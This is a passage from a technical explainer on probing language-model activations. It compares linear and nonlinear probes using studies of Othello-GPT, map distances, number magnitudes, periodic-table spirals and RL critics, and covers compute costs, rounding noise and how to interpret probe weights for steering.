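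The dispute matters even when the only goal is to predict $a$. If $b$ is 1 in every training prompt, then $ab$ equals $a$, and the training data don't distinguish the two directions. A probe that gives them equal weight predicts $(a+ab)/2$, which is correct for every training prompt but 0 for every prompt in which $b$ is −1. Probes don't usually fail this badly on new data, which suggests that directions for accidental combinations, where they exist, are weaker than those for the features themselves.

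### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the board game Othello, a choice of labels that seemed natural turned an easy target into an exclusive-or. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations with 512 coordinates. It received only the names of the squares played, never a board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most probable was illegal in only 0.01% of positions.

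Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. As a control, they also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

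Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A probe that correctly separated occupied squares from empty ones but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong half as often, about 26.5% of the time. The linear probe on the random network had almost exactly this error rate. Even the best linear probe, with an error of 20.4%, identified the colours of only about 62% of the discs, assuming it made no mistakes about which squares were empty.

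The MLP probe did far better, but only on the trained networks. If it had computed the board state itself from a record of the moves, it should also have done well on the random network, which preserves some of that record.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations during a game. They adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output for one chosen square changed, for instance from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because unedited information from earlier moves would otherwise undo the change. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

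The average number of errors was 0.12 across 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, compared with 2.68 for the predictions before the change. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model therefore used the representation that the probe had found, which Li and colleagues concluded was "nonlinear in an essential way".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes did recover the board accurately when the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". "Mine" refers to the pieces of the player about to move.

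The exclusive-or explains how both results can be right. Let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's, and let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when $tm=1$ and white when $tm=-1$. If the network encodes $m$ along one direction, a linear probe for colour has the same problem as the linear probe for true and false statements. A probe trained only on positions with black to move would easily predict a disc's colour, and so would one trained only on positions with white to move, but the two would have opposite weights. These weights cancel when a single probe is trained on both kinds of position.

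Labelling discs "mine or theirs" also suits a model that predicts legal moves, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players. If the model used black and white instead, it would need a separate version of the rule for each colour.

Nanda and colleagues changed the model's moves by adding a multiple of a linear probe's direction to the activations. Li and colleagues' interventions are also consistent with a linear encoding, because the gradient of an MLP probe depends on the activation and so can point one way along the "mine" direction on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. Li and colleagues' experiment established that the model uses the board state, but it couldn't show whether the encoding was nonlinear or whether it was linear and the probe's labels were badly chosen.

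A researcher who suspects that a second feature reverses the relationship between the activations and the target can split the data by a likely candidate and fit a linear probe to each part. If both probes succeed and their weights point in opposite directions, the target is probably an exclusive-or of that feature and another that the network encodes linearly.

### Distances on a map

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, report one of the largest gaps between a linear and a nonlinear probe on a numerical target. They placed 1,024 invented locations on a square map 100 kilometres wide and wrote sentences giving the distance and compass direction between pairs of locations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on these sentences, which never mentioned coordinates.

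The probes for single locations predicted a location's coordinates from the model's activation for its name. For pairs, Xia and colleagues concatenated the two activations and trained probes to predict the distance and direction between the locations. The linear probe used ordinary least squares, and the MLP had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

| Target | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
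| East–west position, R² | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| North–south position, R² | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Distance between two locations, R² | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Distance, average error | 17.89 km | 0.85 km |
| Direction, average error | 51.94° | 3.49° |

The linear probe could find both locations but not the distance between them. Its prediction for a pair with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\hat d = b + w_1\cdot h_1 + w_2\cdot h_2$$

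which is a score for the first location plus a score for the second. A location near the edge of the map is farther from other locations on average than one in the middle, and these scores can reflect that. But a location's score is the same whatever the other location is, so the sum can't depend on whether the two are close together.

A linear probe that reads the two activations side by side can only add a separate score for each, which limits its accuracy. If the locations are spread evenly over a square, the best such sum has an R² of about 0.23, whatever form the activations take. The probe's R² of 0.20 is close to that limit. Xia and colleagues suggest that joining the activations may have contributed to the poor result, and by this calculation, joining them explains nearly all of it.

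An MLP can compute the distance because its hidden units can combine the two locations. One unit can take the difference between their east–west positions, another the difference between their north–south positions, and others a mixture of both. For example, eight pairs of ReLU units can compute the absolute difference between the two locations' positions along eight evenly spaced compass directions, one pair per direction. The average of the eight values is close to $2/\pi$ times the true distance, so multiplying it by a constant recovers the distance to within about 1%. This takes 16 hidden units, far fewer than the probe had.

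The MLP could therefore have succeeded even if the model stores no distances, because the probe could have calculated them from the coordinates. Someone who knows the formula can do this without a nonlinear probe, by predicting each location's coordinates with a linear probe and applying Pythagoras' theorem. If the errors in the coordinates are independent, the linear probe's reported accuracy implies an R² of about 0.94 for distance instead of 0.20.

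The smaller gap for single locations may have another cause. Qwen2.5-0.5B's activations have 896 coordinates, and Xia and colleagues trained on 90% of the locations, or about 922. With so few more locations than coordinates, unpenalised least squares would add about 35 times the noise variance to the squared error in Hastie and colleagues' idealised setting. The linear probe's squared error for the east–west position was 21.2, against 1.2 for the MLP, and a ridge penalty might remove much of the difference.

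In another experiment, they trained a version of the model on routes, such as going east along one road for three kilometres and then north along another, and probed for the current position after each step. The linear probe had an R² of 0.68 for the east–west position, and the MLP had 0.99. Too few examples is a less likely cause here, because they had 20,000 training routes. The position after a step depends on the distance travelled multiplied by the direction of travel, and a linear probe can't calculate this product if the model hasn't already done so.

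### Numbers of very different sizes

A change of scale can also make a target linear. Suppose a model encodes the logarithm of a number along one direction, and the numbers range from 10 to 10 billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A linear probe can predict the logarithm with an R² of 1. The best linear probe for the number itself has an R² of only 0.26, because nearly all the variance comes from the few largest numbers.

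In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. They trained ridge probes to predict the base-2 logarithms of the numbers in the question and of the model's answer. The probes had a high R² at every layer for both. MLP probes with 256 hidden units showed no clear advantage.

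The probes were much worse at recovering exact values. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions came within 1% of the correct number. R² can still be high because the logarithms cover such a wide range. Their standard deviation is about 8.6, so an R² of 0.999 still leaves a typical error of 0.27, which corresponds to a number about 20% too large. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the exact value nonlinearly or may not encode it precisely at all. Their MLP probes didn't do clearly better, so any nonlinear code would have to be hard for a small network to read.

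They also tested whether Mistral-7B uses the probe's direction to produce its answer. Following the method of Nanda and colleagues, they added the direction to the model's activations at six consecutive layers. At the best layers, the answer became larger in 73% of cases. This criterion is loose, because an answer that was too large by any amount counted as a success.

Another of their experiments suggests that addition relies on something other than the logarithm. For the sum of 5,678 and 1,234, they replaced the activation at the digit 7 with the one from the same position in 9,999. The answer changed from 6,912 to 6,932, as if only that digit had become a 9, even though the activation at each digit also contains the approximate size of the number so far. The model may therefore represent a number both as an overall size and as separate digits, and a probe trained on logarithms finds only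 the size.

Logarithms also work poorly for numbers that can be negative or close to zero. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, designed a probe that handles the scale separately. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and probed for the next number it would predict, before it had generated any digits.

Their magnitude-factorised probe consists of two small neural networks. The first classifies the number's order of magnitude, $m=\lfloor\log_{10}|y|\rfloor$. The second predicts the number divided by $10^m$. For −340, the order of magnitude is 2 and the scaled value is −3.4. The final prediction is a weighted average over the three most probable orders of magnitude, so it doesn't depend on a single one when the classification is uncertain.

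Piskorz and colleagues compared this design with ordinary MLP probes on series with values between −1 and 1. All the probes had hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives their squared errors for the model's single most likely continuation and for the mean and median of 100 sampled continuations:

| Target | Magnitude-factorised | MLP | MLP with logarithmic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |
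| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

Logarithmic scaling made the MLP considerably worse on the first target and hardly changed its results on the others. A likely reason is that a logarithm treats the step from 0.001 to 0.002 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 1. Training on that scale therefore fits small differences between tiny numbers, which barely affect the squared error on the original scale. A transformation that suits numbers from 10 to 10 billion may not suit numbers between −1 and 1.

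The new probe reduced the error by 33% to 42%, relative to the better MLP for the mean and the unscaled MLP for the other two targets. The gains look smaller when expressed as R². For the most likely continuation, always predicting the training average gives an error of 0.273, so R² is about 0.95 for the new probe, 0.91 for the unscaled MLP and 0.85 for the scaled one. The new probe also uses two networks and the MLP only one, so part of its advantage may come from its size. Piskorz and colleagues didn't include a linear probe, so their comparison shows that an MLP can miss information, but it doesn't show whether the missing part was nonlinear.

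### Days on a circle, elements on a spiral

Days of the week have no largest value, since Monday follows Sunday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent days and months in circles when they work on problems such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with the first coordinate equal to $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and the second to $\sin(2\pi k/7)$, where $k$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best linear fit for $k$ has an R² of 0.66. It predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, which are the values for Wednesday and Friday. Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but have the lowest and highest values of $k$, so the fit pulls both predictions towards the middle.

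As with longitude, a researcher can train a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the day's angle instead of the day's number $k$, and then work out the day from the angle. The encoding is curved in $k$ but linear in the sine and cosine, so whether it counts as nonlinear depends on the chosen target as well as on the network.

A curved encoding can also lie along a single direction. For example, a coordinate $x$ may be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a feature present when $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A linear probe has an R² of 0 because the feature is equally common on both sides of zero. A tree needs only two splits. The first, at −0.5, explains a third of the variance, and the second, at 0.5, explains the rest. The greedy search can find these splits because the first one already improves the fit, which no first split does with exclusive-or.

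Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for a spiral in LLMs' representations of the periodic table. The atomic number rises from one element to the next, while chemical properties repeat as the elements pass through the table's 18 columns, called groups. A spiral can represent both patterns, with the atomic number $r$ as its height and the group $g$ determining its angle, $\theta=2\pi g/18$.

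The researchers tested different shapes by intervening on Llama-3.1-70B, using the first 50 elements. For each shape, they fitted a linear map from the activations, reduced to their principal components, to positions on the shape. To produce an activation for magnesium without using the model's own, for example, they started from the average activation of the other elements, calculated how far its position was from magnesium's place on the shape, and moved the activation by the corresponding amount. They inserted the result at layer 20 while the model read a prompt asking for the atomic number of an unnamed element.

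| Shape | Answers within two of the correct atomic number | R² of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line ($r$) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid (atomic number, group and row) | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral ($\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $r$) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral ($r\cos\theta$, $r\sin\theta$, $r$) | 72% | 0.82 |
| Straight line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
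| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

Guessing at random from 1 to 50 would come within two of the correct number about 10% of the time, so shuffling the atomic numbers reduced the straight line's accuracy to chance. The spiral with shuffled angles did worse than the straight line, so the angles helped only when they matched the elements' groups. The number of coordinates can't explain the spirals' advantage either, because the grid also has three.

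The evidence for a spiral is mixed. The straight line had the highest R², with a typical error of about 5, compared with 6 or 7 for the spirals. The spirals produced more answers that were nearly right, but their other errors were larger. Lei and Cooper prefer to count the nearly right answers because the model's representations of numbers that are far apart don't consistently reflect the size of the gap.

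The last row fits their explanation less well. Plain numbers don't belong to chemical groups, yet the widening spiral brought 48% of the answers within two, more than the straight line did for elements. Some of the benefit may come from giving each number a more distinctive position, whether or not it reflects chemistry. Testing the straight line on the same prompts about plain numbers would help separate the two effects.

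## What the extra flexibility costs

A researcher who fits one probe to one layer will hardly notice the difference in compute between these methods. The difference grows when she tunes each probe, repeats the work at every layer, or refits the probe while the language model is still training.

The table compares five probes for the release-year data, where $n$ is the number of training prompts (4,000) and $p$ is the number of coordinates (4,096). It assumes 3,000 support vectors for the RBF probe, five prompts in each leaf of the single tree, and 300 trees of depth 6 in the boosted ensemble.

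| Probe | Numbers stored | Work per prediction | Training time grows with | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4,097 | 4,096 multiplications | $pn\min(p,n)$ | $\lambda$ |
| Linear SVR | 4,097 | 4,096 multiplications | $pn^2$ to $pn^3$ | $C$, $\varepsilon$ |
| RBF SVR | 12.3 million | 12.3 million multiplications | $pn^2$ to $pn^3$ | $C$, $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ |
| Single tree | about 2,400 | about 10 comparisons | $pn\log n$ | Pruning price, or depth and leaf size |
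| Boosted trees | up to 57,000 | up to 1,800 comparisons | $pn$ × trees × depth | Number of trees, depth, learning rate and others |

### Storage and prediction

The RBF probe has to store all its support vectors, each with 4,096 coordinates, because it compares every new activation with them. At four bytes per number, it takes up 49 megabytes, while a linear probe takes up 16 kilobytes. Linear SVR also has support vectors, but the researcher can multiply each one by its coefficient, add them up and keep only the resulting weights.

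A larger tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the RBF probe smaller. If its training errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, about 3,000 of the 4,000 prompts fall outside a tolerance of 3.2 years. Reducing that number to 1,000 would require a tolerance of about 11.5 years, assuming the errors stay the same, and training would then not penalize most of them.

Another option is to reduce the activations to 50 principal components. Storing the support vectors then takes only 150,000 numbers, plus about 205,000 to convert new activations into components. However, the components may leave out the direction that represents the release year.

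Trees are the cheapest to run. A boosted ensemble looks at no more than 1,800 coordinates per prediction, fewer than a linear probe does.

These differences are small compared with the compute the language model uses. The smallest Llama-2 model has about 7 billion parameters and multiplies by nearly all of them for each token. An RBF probe at one layer adds less than 0.2% to that compute, and one at each of the 32 layers adds about 6%. The compute needed for prediction matters mainly when nonlinear probes run continuously at many layers.

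### Training time

The guide to an old release of scikit-learn gives SVR's training time as between $O(pn^2)$ and $O(pn^3)$, so training on ten times as many prompts takes 100 to 1,000 times as long. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give a time in seconds.

The solver's cache partly determines where a dataset falls in this range. It stores similarities so the solver doesn't have to recompute them. The full table for 4,000 prompts has 16 million similarities and fits in 64 megabytes. For 40,000 prompts it would need 6.4 gigabytes. The documentation for DASF, a library that wraps scikit-learn's support vector code, warns that training the classification version may be impractical beyond tens of thousands of examples and suggests a separate linear solver for large datasets.

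Ridge regression also starts with a large calculation, about 66 billion multiplications to find the dot products between all pairs of training activations. But it then has an exact solution, and one decomposition of the data works for every value of $\lambda$, because changing $\lambda$ changes only the multipliers in Hastie's formula. Computing the weights for each new $\lambda$ takes about 16 million multiplications, so trying ten penalties takes barely more computation than trying one. Once there are more prompts than coordinates, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of prompts.

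To grow a tree, the algorithm sorts the prompts along each coordinate, then examines every coordinate of every prompt at each level. A tree with ten levels takes about 160 million such steps, and boosting with 300 trees of depth 6 takes about 29 billion. Ridge regression takes a similar number of steps to boosting but is likely to finish sooner, because computers do large matrix multiplications very efficiently.

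In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured training times for classification probes. Their own probe is logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty. They compared it with xRFM, a version of the kernel-based Recursive Feature Machine, and GCS, which estimates a distribution of linear directions instead of a single one. They trained all three at every layer of seven language models on six datasets.

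Logistic regression had the lowest median time per layer in all 42 combinations of model and dataset, with accuracy close to xRFM's. It was fastest even though its fitting procedure tries 100 penalties at each layer, starting each fit from the previous solution to save time. Gao and colleagues plot the times on a logarithmic scale but don't state the ratios. They also ran each competing method with its original developers' setup, so part of the gap may come from the software.

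The penalty can reduce the time needed to fit a classifier. In 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, a linear classifier separated the two classes of training examples perfectly. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always improves the fit, so the optimiser keeps enlarging them until it reaches its iteration limit.

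### Eighty layers and five folds

Suppose the researcher repeats her study on the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers and 8,192 coordinates per activation, using five-fold cross-validation at each layer. Ridge regression needs 80 × 5 = 400 decompositions, because each decomposition can be reused for all ten penalties. The RBF probe needs a separate fit for each of the 45 random combinations of settings calculated earlier, or 80 × 5 × 45 = 18,000 fits.

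If a ridge decomposition and an SVR fit each take 30 seconds, the ridge search takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the RBF search takes 150 hours. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, would reduce the ridge search to one decomposition per layer, or 40 minutes in total. Trying 45 combinations for boosted ensembles of 300 trees would require growing 5.4 million trees.

She can't avoid this by keeping the default settings. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* says the choice of kernel and penalty is crucial when there are far more coordinates than examples, and here each fold has 8,192 coordinates and 3,200 training prompts.

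She can speed up the RBF search by computing the squared distances between activations once per layer. They don't depend on the three settings, so she can reuse them for every combination and every fold. The solver still has to run 18,000 times, but it no longer has to recompute the distances from the 8,192 coordinates each time.

She would save more time by running ridge regression at every layer and tuning the RBF probe only at the five layers where ridge does best. That takes 1,125 fits, or about 9 hours. But she could miss a layer where only a nonlinear probe works, for example because the target there is an exclusive-or. If she wants to know where nonlinear information appears, tuning at every eighth layer is safer and takes 2,250 fits.

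All the probes require the same computation to extract the activations. The largest Llama-2 model has 70 billion parameters, so 5,000 prompts of ten tokens each need about $3.5\times10^{15}$ multiplications. Hardware that performs 50 trillion per second would take 70 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. One pass through the model gives the activations at all 80 layers, which take up 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

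For short prompts, most of the time goes into fitting and tuning. If each prompt were a document of 10,000 tokens, extraction would take over 19 hours, but fitting would take no longer than before because each document still supplies one activation per layer. The ridge search would then take little time compared with extraction, while the full RBF search would still take more than seven times as long as extraction.

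### Labelled data

Labels can cost more than computing time, particularly if people have to write them. A general quadratic function of 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million weights, and 4,000 labels are far too few to determine them all. A kernel method with a suitable penalty can still learn a simple quadratic target, but only if the target suits the kernel.

A balanced tree with five prompts in each leaf needs about 5,000 prompts to make ten splits per prediction, and more than five million to make twenty. A single tree therefore can't combine evidence from many coordinates without a very large dataset. Boosting needs less data because each of its trees can be shallow and still be trained on all the prompts.

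Even linear probes need more labels when activations have more coordinates. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples while keeping the number of coordinates fixed, then compared the probe's accuracy with the prediction of a theory in which accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to coordinates. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90. For each combination, they report the result for the penalty that gave the best agreement, which makes the theory look somewhat more accurate than it is.

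### Refitting a probe during training

The amount of computation needed to fit a predictor matters most when the language model keeps changing. In one form of reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. Comparing each mark with the model's predicted success rate on that question makes training steadier. The prediction often comes from a second language model of the same size, called a critic, but training the critic roughly doubles the computation required.

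*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a ridge probe, in a method called POISE. For the model Qwen3-4B, the probe's 5,123 inputs consist of two average activations, one over the last ten tokens of the question and one over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning, and three measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token. Collecting these inputs requires no extra pass, since training already runs the model on the same text. But every training step changes the model, so POISE also updates the probe at every step.

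To choose the probe, Choi and colleagues kept the language model fixed and compared ridge regression with seven MLPs on mathematics problems. The success rate runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.124 means 12.4 percentage points. These are the results for ridge regression and four of the MLPs:

| Probe | Average error | Correlation with measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.124 | 0.834 |
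| MLP, depth 1, width 512 | 0.154 | 0.778 |
| MLP, depth 3, width 512 | 0.123 | 0.780 |
| MLP, depth 3, width 1,024 | 0.117 | 0.801 |
| MLP, depth 9, width 512 | 0.133 | 0.814 |

The best MLP reduced the average error by about 6%, but none of the seven matched ridge regression's correlation. The two measures can disagree because ridge regression's penalty pulls predictions towards the average, and correlation ignores this change in scale. Choi and colleagues give no intervals for these differences, so the table doesn't establish which probe is more accurate.

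They chose ridge regression because it takes much less computation to refit and has fewer settings, though they don't report fitting times. The sizes of the probes make the claim about computation plausible. The MLP with the lowest error has about 7.3 million parameters if its depth counts hidden layers, compared with 5,124 for ridge regression. Ridge regression's penalty still needs attention, since they used 0.01 for Qwen3-4B and 100 for another model, OLMo-3-7B.

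POISE also did slightly better than training with a full-sized critic, averaging 58.1 against 57.2 across 17 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and 49.9 against 49.3 for OLMo-3-7B. POISE generated two answers to each question and the other method generated one, so the comparison isn't purely between a probe and a critic. Choi and colleagues didn't test trees or SVR.

### Numerical noise

A language model's activations can differ slightly between two runs on the same text. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when they handle more prompts at once, and each order produces different rounding errors. Number formats with fewer digits make these errors larger.

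Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether this changes the output of classification probes. The 768 probes were logistic regressions and MLPs with one or three hidden layers, trained to recognise spam messages or positive film reviews. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one configuration of a language model, then tested it with other batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) and number formats.

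For probes that read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. For probes that read the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed. Their accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Most of the changes at the twentieth token occurred because rounding had altered the generated text. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model generates, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed and in 0.15% where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

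Flexibility made little difference. At generated tokens, accuracy changed by an average of 0.33 points for logistic regression, 0.24 for MLPs with one hidden layer and 0.28 for MLPs with three. Khatri trained each probe only once, so these gaps may be due to chance.

Khatri didn't test trees, SVR or numerical targets, so the estimates for them here are calculated. With a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1% of their length. If this noise is random and the 4,096 coordinates are independent and standardised, the similarities used by an RBF probe with the default bandwidth would change by about 0.05%, which would barely affect its predictions. A narrow bandwidth would make the probe more sensitive, since each prediction would depend on a few close neighbours. Khatri found that rounding changes which activations are nearest to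 each other, and infers that nearest-neighbour probes are more vulnerable to it.

A tree's prediction jumps when a coordinate crosses a threshold. In the tree for six songs, moving $x_1$ from 3.49 to 3.51 can change the predicted year from 1962 to 1992. With 1% noise, a coordinate crosses a threshold at its median about 0.3% of the time, so after ten splits on different coordinates, about 3% of predictions would come from a different leaf. A boosted ensemble makes up to 1,800 comparisons, and about six of them could change between runs. Each change affects only one tree's small contribution, so the prediction would change often but usually not by much.

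A researcher who plans to use a tree probe can measure this by running the same prompts at two batch sizes and comparing the predicted years.

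## What can be read from a fitted probe

A probe may be called interpretable because a person can follow how it gets from an activation to a prediction, or because its parameters reveal something about the network, such as where it stores release years. The tree for six songs is interpretable in the first sense, since anyone can apply its two splits by hand, but we learn nothing about a network from that alone. A linear probe comes closer to the second sense because its weights define a direction that researchers can test on the network itself. However, the largest weights don't necessarily mark the coordinates that carry the information.

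### The weight vector as a direction

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate, so its weights form a vector in the same space as the activations. Let $v=w/\|w\|$ be that vector scaled to length 1. Moving an activation a distance $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the prediction by $\alpha\|w\|$, the largest change that a move of that length can produce.

Researchers use this for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. They add a multiple of the probe's direction at some layer,

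$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

and let the remaining layers continue from there. If the weights of the release-year probe have a length of 4, each unit of distance is worth four years, so raising the prediction from 1975 to 1995 takes an $\alpha$ of 5.

Gao and colleagues choose $\alpha$ in much the same way for their classification probes. They take the smallest step that brings the probe's output to an extreme probability, such as 0.9999. The output reached its target in every case, but the formula guarantees this, so it is not evidence about the language model's behaviour. The step sizes are more informative, with a median between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and direction, and a maximum of 249. A step that long may produce an activation unlike any the language model normally computes.

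A researcher who standardises the coordinates before fitting has to divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before steering. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and both have a weight of 1 after standardising. In the original units, their weights are 0.1 and 2, so a ranking of coordinates by weight depends on the units.

### Large weights on coordinates without signal

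The ranking can mislead even when the units are comparable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using examples from brain recordings. The same algebra applies to activations.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is $s+d$, where $s$ is the release year and $d$ is the length of the title. The second coordinate is just $d$, and the two quantities are independent. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equally large, although the second coordinate contains no information about the year. Haufe and colleagues point out that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the coordinates carries the signal.

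A coordinate without signal can have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ by 3 on the first coordinate and are equal on the second, and the noise in the two coordinates is negatively correlated. Alone, the first coordinate has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, which cancels some of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.92.

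Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which uses the correction to locate speech signals in the brain, gives the general formula for several targets. With a single target, it reduces to

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\hat y$ is the prediction. The result, $a$, is the probe's pattern. Its entry for coordinate $j$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\hat y)/\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)$, or how much that coordinate rises on average when the prediction rises by 1.

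If $s$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ a variance of 4, the calculation for the first example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the prediction is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second coordinate. In the two-class example, the pattern also points along (1, 0), 63 degrees from the weights.

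However, the pattern makes a poor probe. With (1, 0) as weights, the probe would predict the year from $s+d$, and its R² would be only 0.2 even with the best scaling.

*Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies the correction to linear SVR that predicts people's ages from brain scans. It stresses that the correction uses each input's covariance with the predicted age, so the result differs from a simple correlation between each input and the actual age. The difference depends on the fitting method. With unpenalised least squares, the training errors are uncorrelated with every coordinate, so on the training data each coordinate has the same covariance with the predicted values as with the actual values. The researcher could then get the same pattern, up to its scale, without fitting a probe.

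A ridge penalty moves the weights themselves towards the pattern. In the example with the title length, the second weight divided by the first is

$$-\frac{4}{4+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty per training example. The ratio is −1 without a penalty, −0.5 when $\lambda$ is 4 and −0.1 when it is 36. Two researchers with the same data but different penalties could therefore read different things from their weights.

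The pattern also depends on the prompts. If later songs in the dataset have longer titles, $s$ and $d$ are correlated, and the pattern has a nonzero entry for the second coordinate. The pattern describes which coordinates vary with the predicted year in these data, whatever the cause.

### Steering with weights or patterns

The distinction matters for steering because the weights and the pattern give different directions. In the example, songs with later years have activations further along (1, 0). Adding the weights, (1, −1), also raises the predicted year, but it lowers the second coordinate, as if the title had become shorter. If later layers use that coordinate for the title's length, the model's output may change in ways the researcher didn't intend.

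Removing a direction has similar side effects. The usual method subtracts the activation's component along a unit vector $v$:

$$\bar h=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Removing the direction of the weights turns $(s+d,\ d)$ into $(s/2+d,\ s/2+d)$. The second coordinate, which contained only the title's length, now also contains some of the year. Removing the direction of the pattern instead gives $(0,\ d)$, which no longer contains the year but keeps the title's length.

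*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects in image models by removing a concept's direction from images that don't contain the concept and checking whether a classifier's performance on its usual task changes. Linear support vector machines separated images with and without a concept especially well, but removing their directions still harmed the classifier, often more than removing directions found by sparse autoencoders, so accuracy was a poor guide to side effects. Some linear methods separated the concepts about as well as the nonlinear probes, which included a support vector machine with an RBF kernel.

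The comparison includes both a pattern computed from the labels, $\operatorname{Cov}(h,y)/\operatorname{Var}(y)$, and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For a yes-or-no label, these are the same vector, so the common method of steering a language model with a difference in means uses a pattern.

### Reading a tree

We can explain each prediction of a regression tree by following its path from the first split to a leaf. The path also shows what would change the prediction. For instance, the earlier tree dated a song with the activation (5, 2) to 1992, but would have dated it to 2010 if $x_2$ had been above 4.5.

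A path through a regression tree fitted to real activations might be "coordinate 812 is above 0.4 and coordinate 3,071 is at most −1.2". A person can check this in seconds, but nobody knows what either coordinate stands for, and rotating the activations would produce a different path. The path is more useful if the inputs are sparse autoencoder latents with reliable descriptions, because each threshold then applies to something a person can recognise.

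Single trees are also unstable. Suppose two independent coordinates have correlations of 0.31 and 0.30 with the release year. In about a third of samples of 4,000 prompts, the weaker one gives the better first split by chance. Each branch then gets different prompts, so every later split may change too. Trees grown from two samples could predict equally well but reach the same prediction through entirely different splits. Before interpreting a path, the researcher can refit the tree on resampled prompts and count how often the same coordinates appear.

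A forest has too many paths to read, so people usually summarise it with an importance score for each coordinate. One common score is the total reduction in squared error from the splits on that coordinate. In the tree for six songs, the split on $x_1$ reduces the error by 1,944 and the split on $x_2$ reduces it by 216, so their shares are 90% and 10%.

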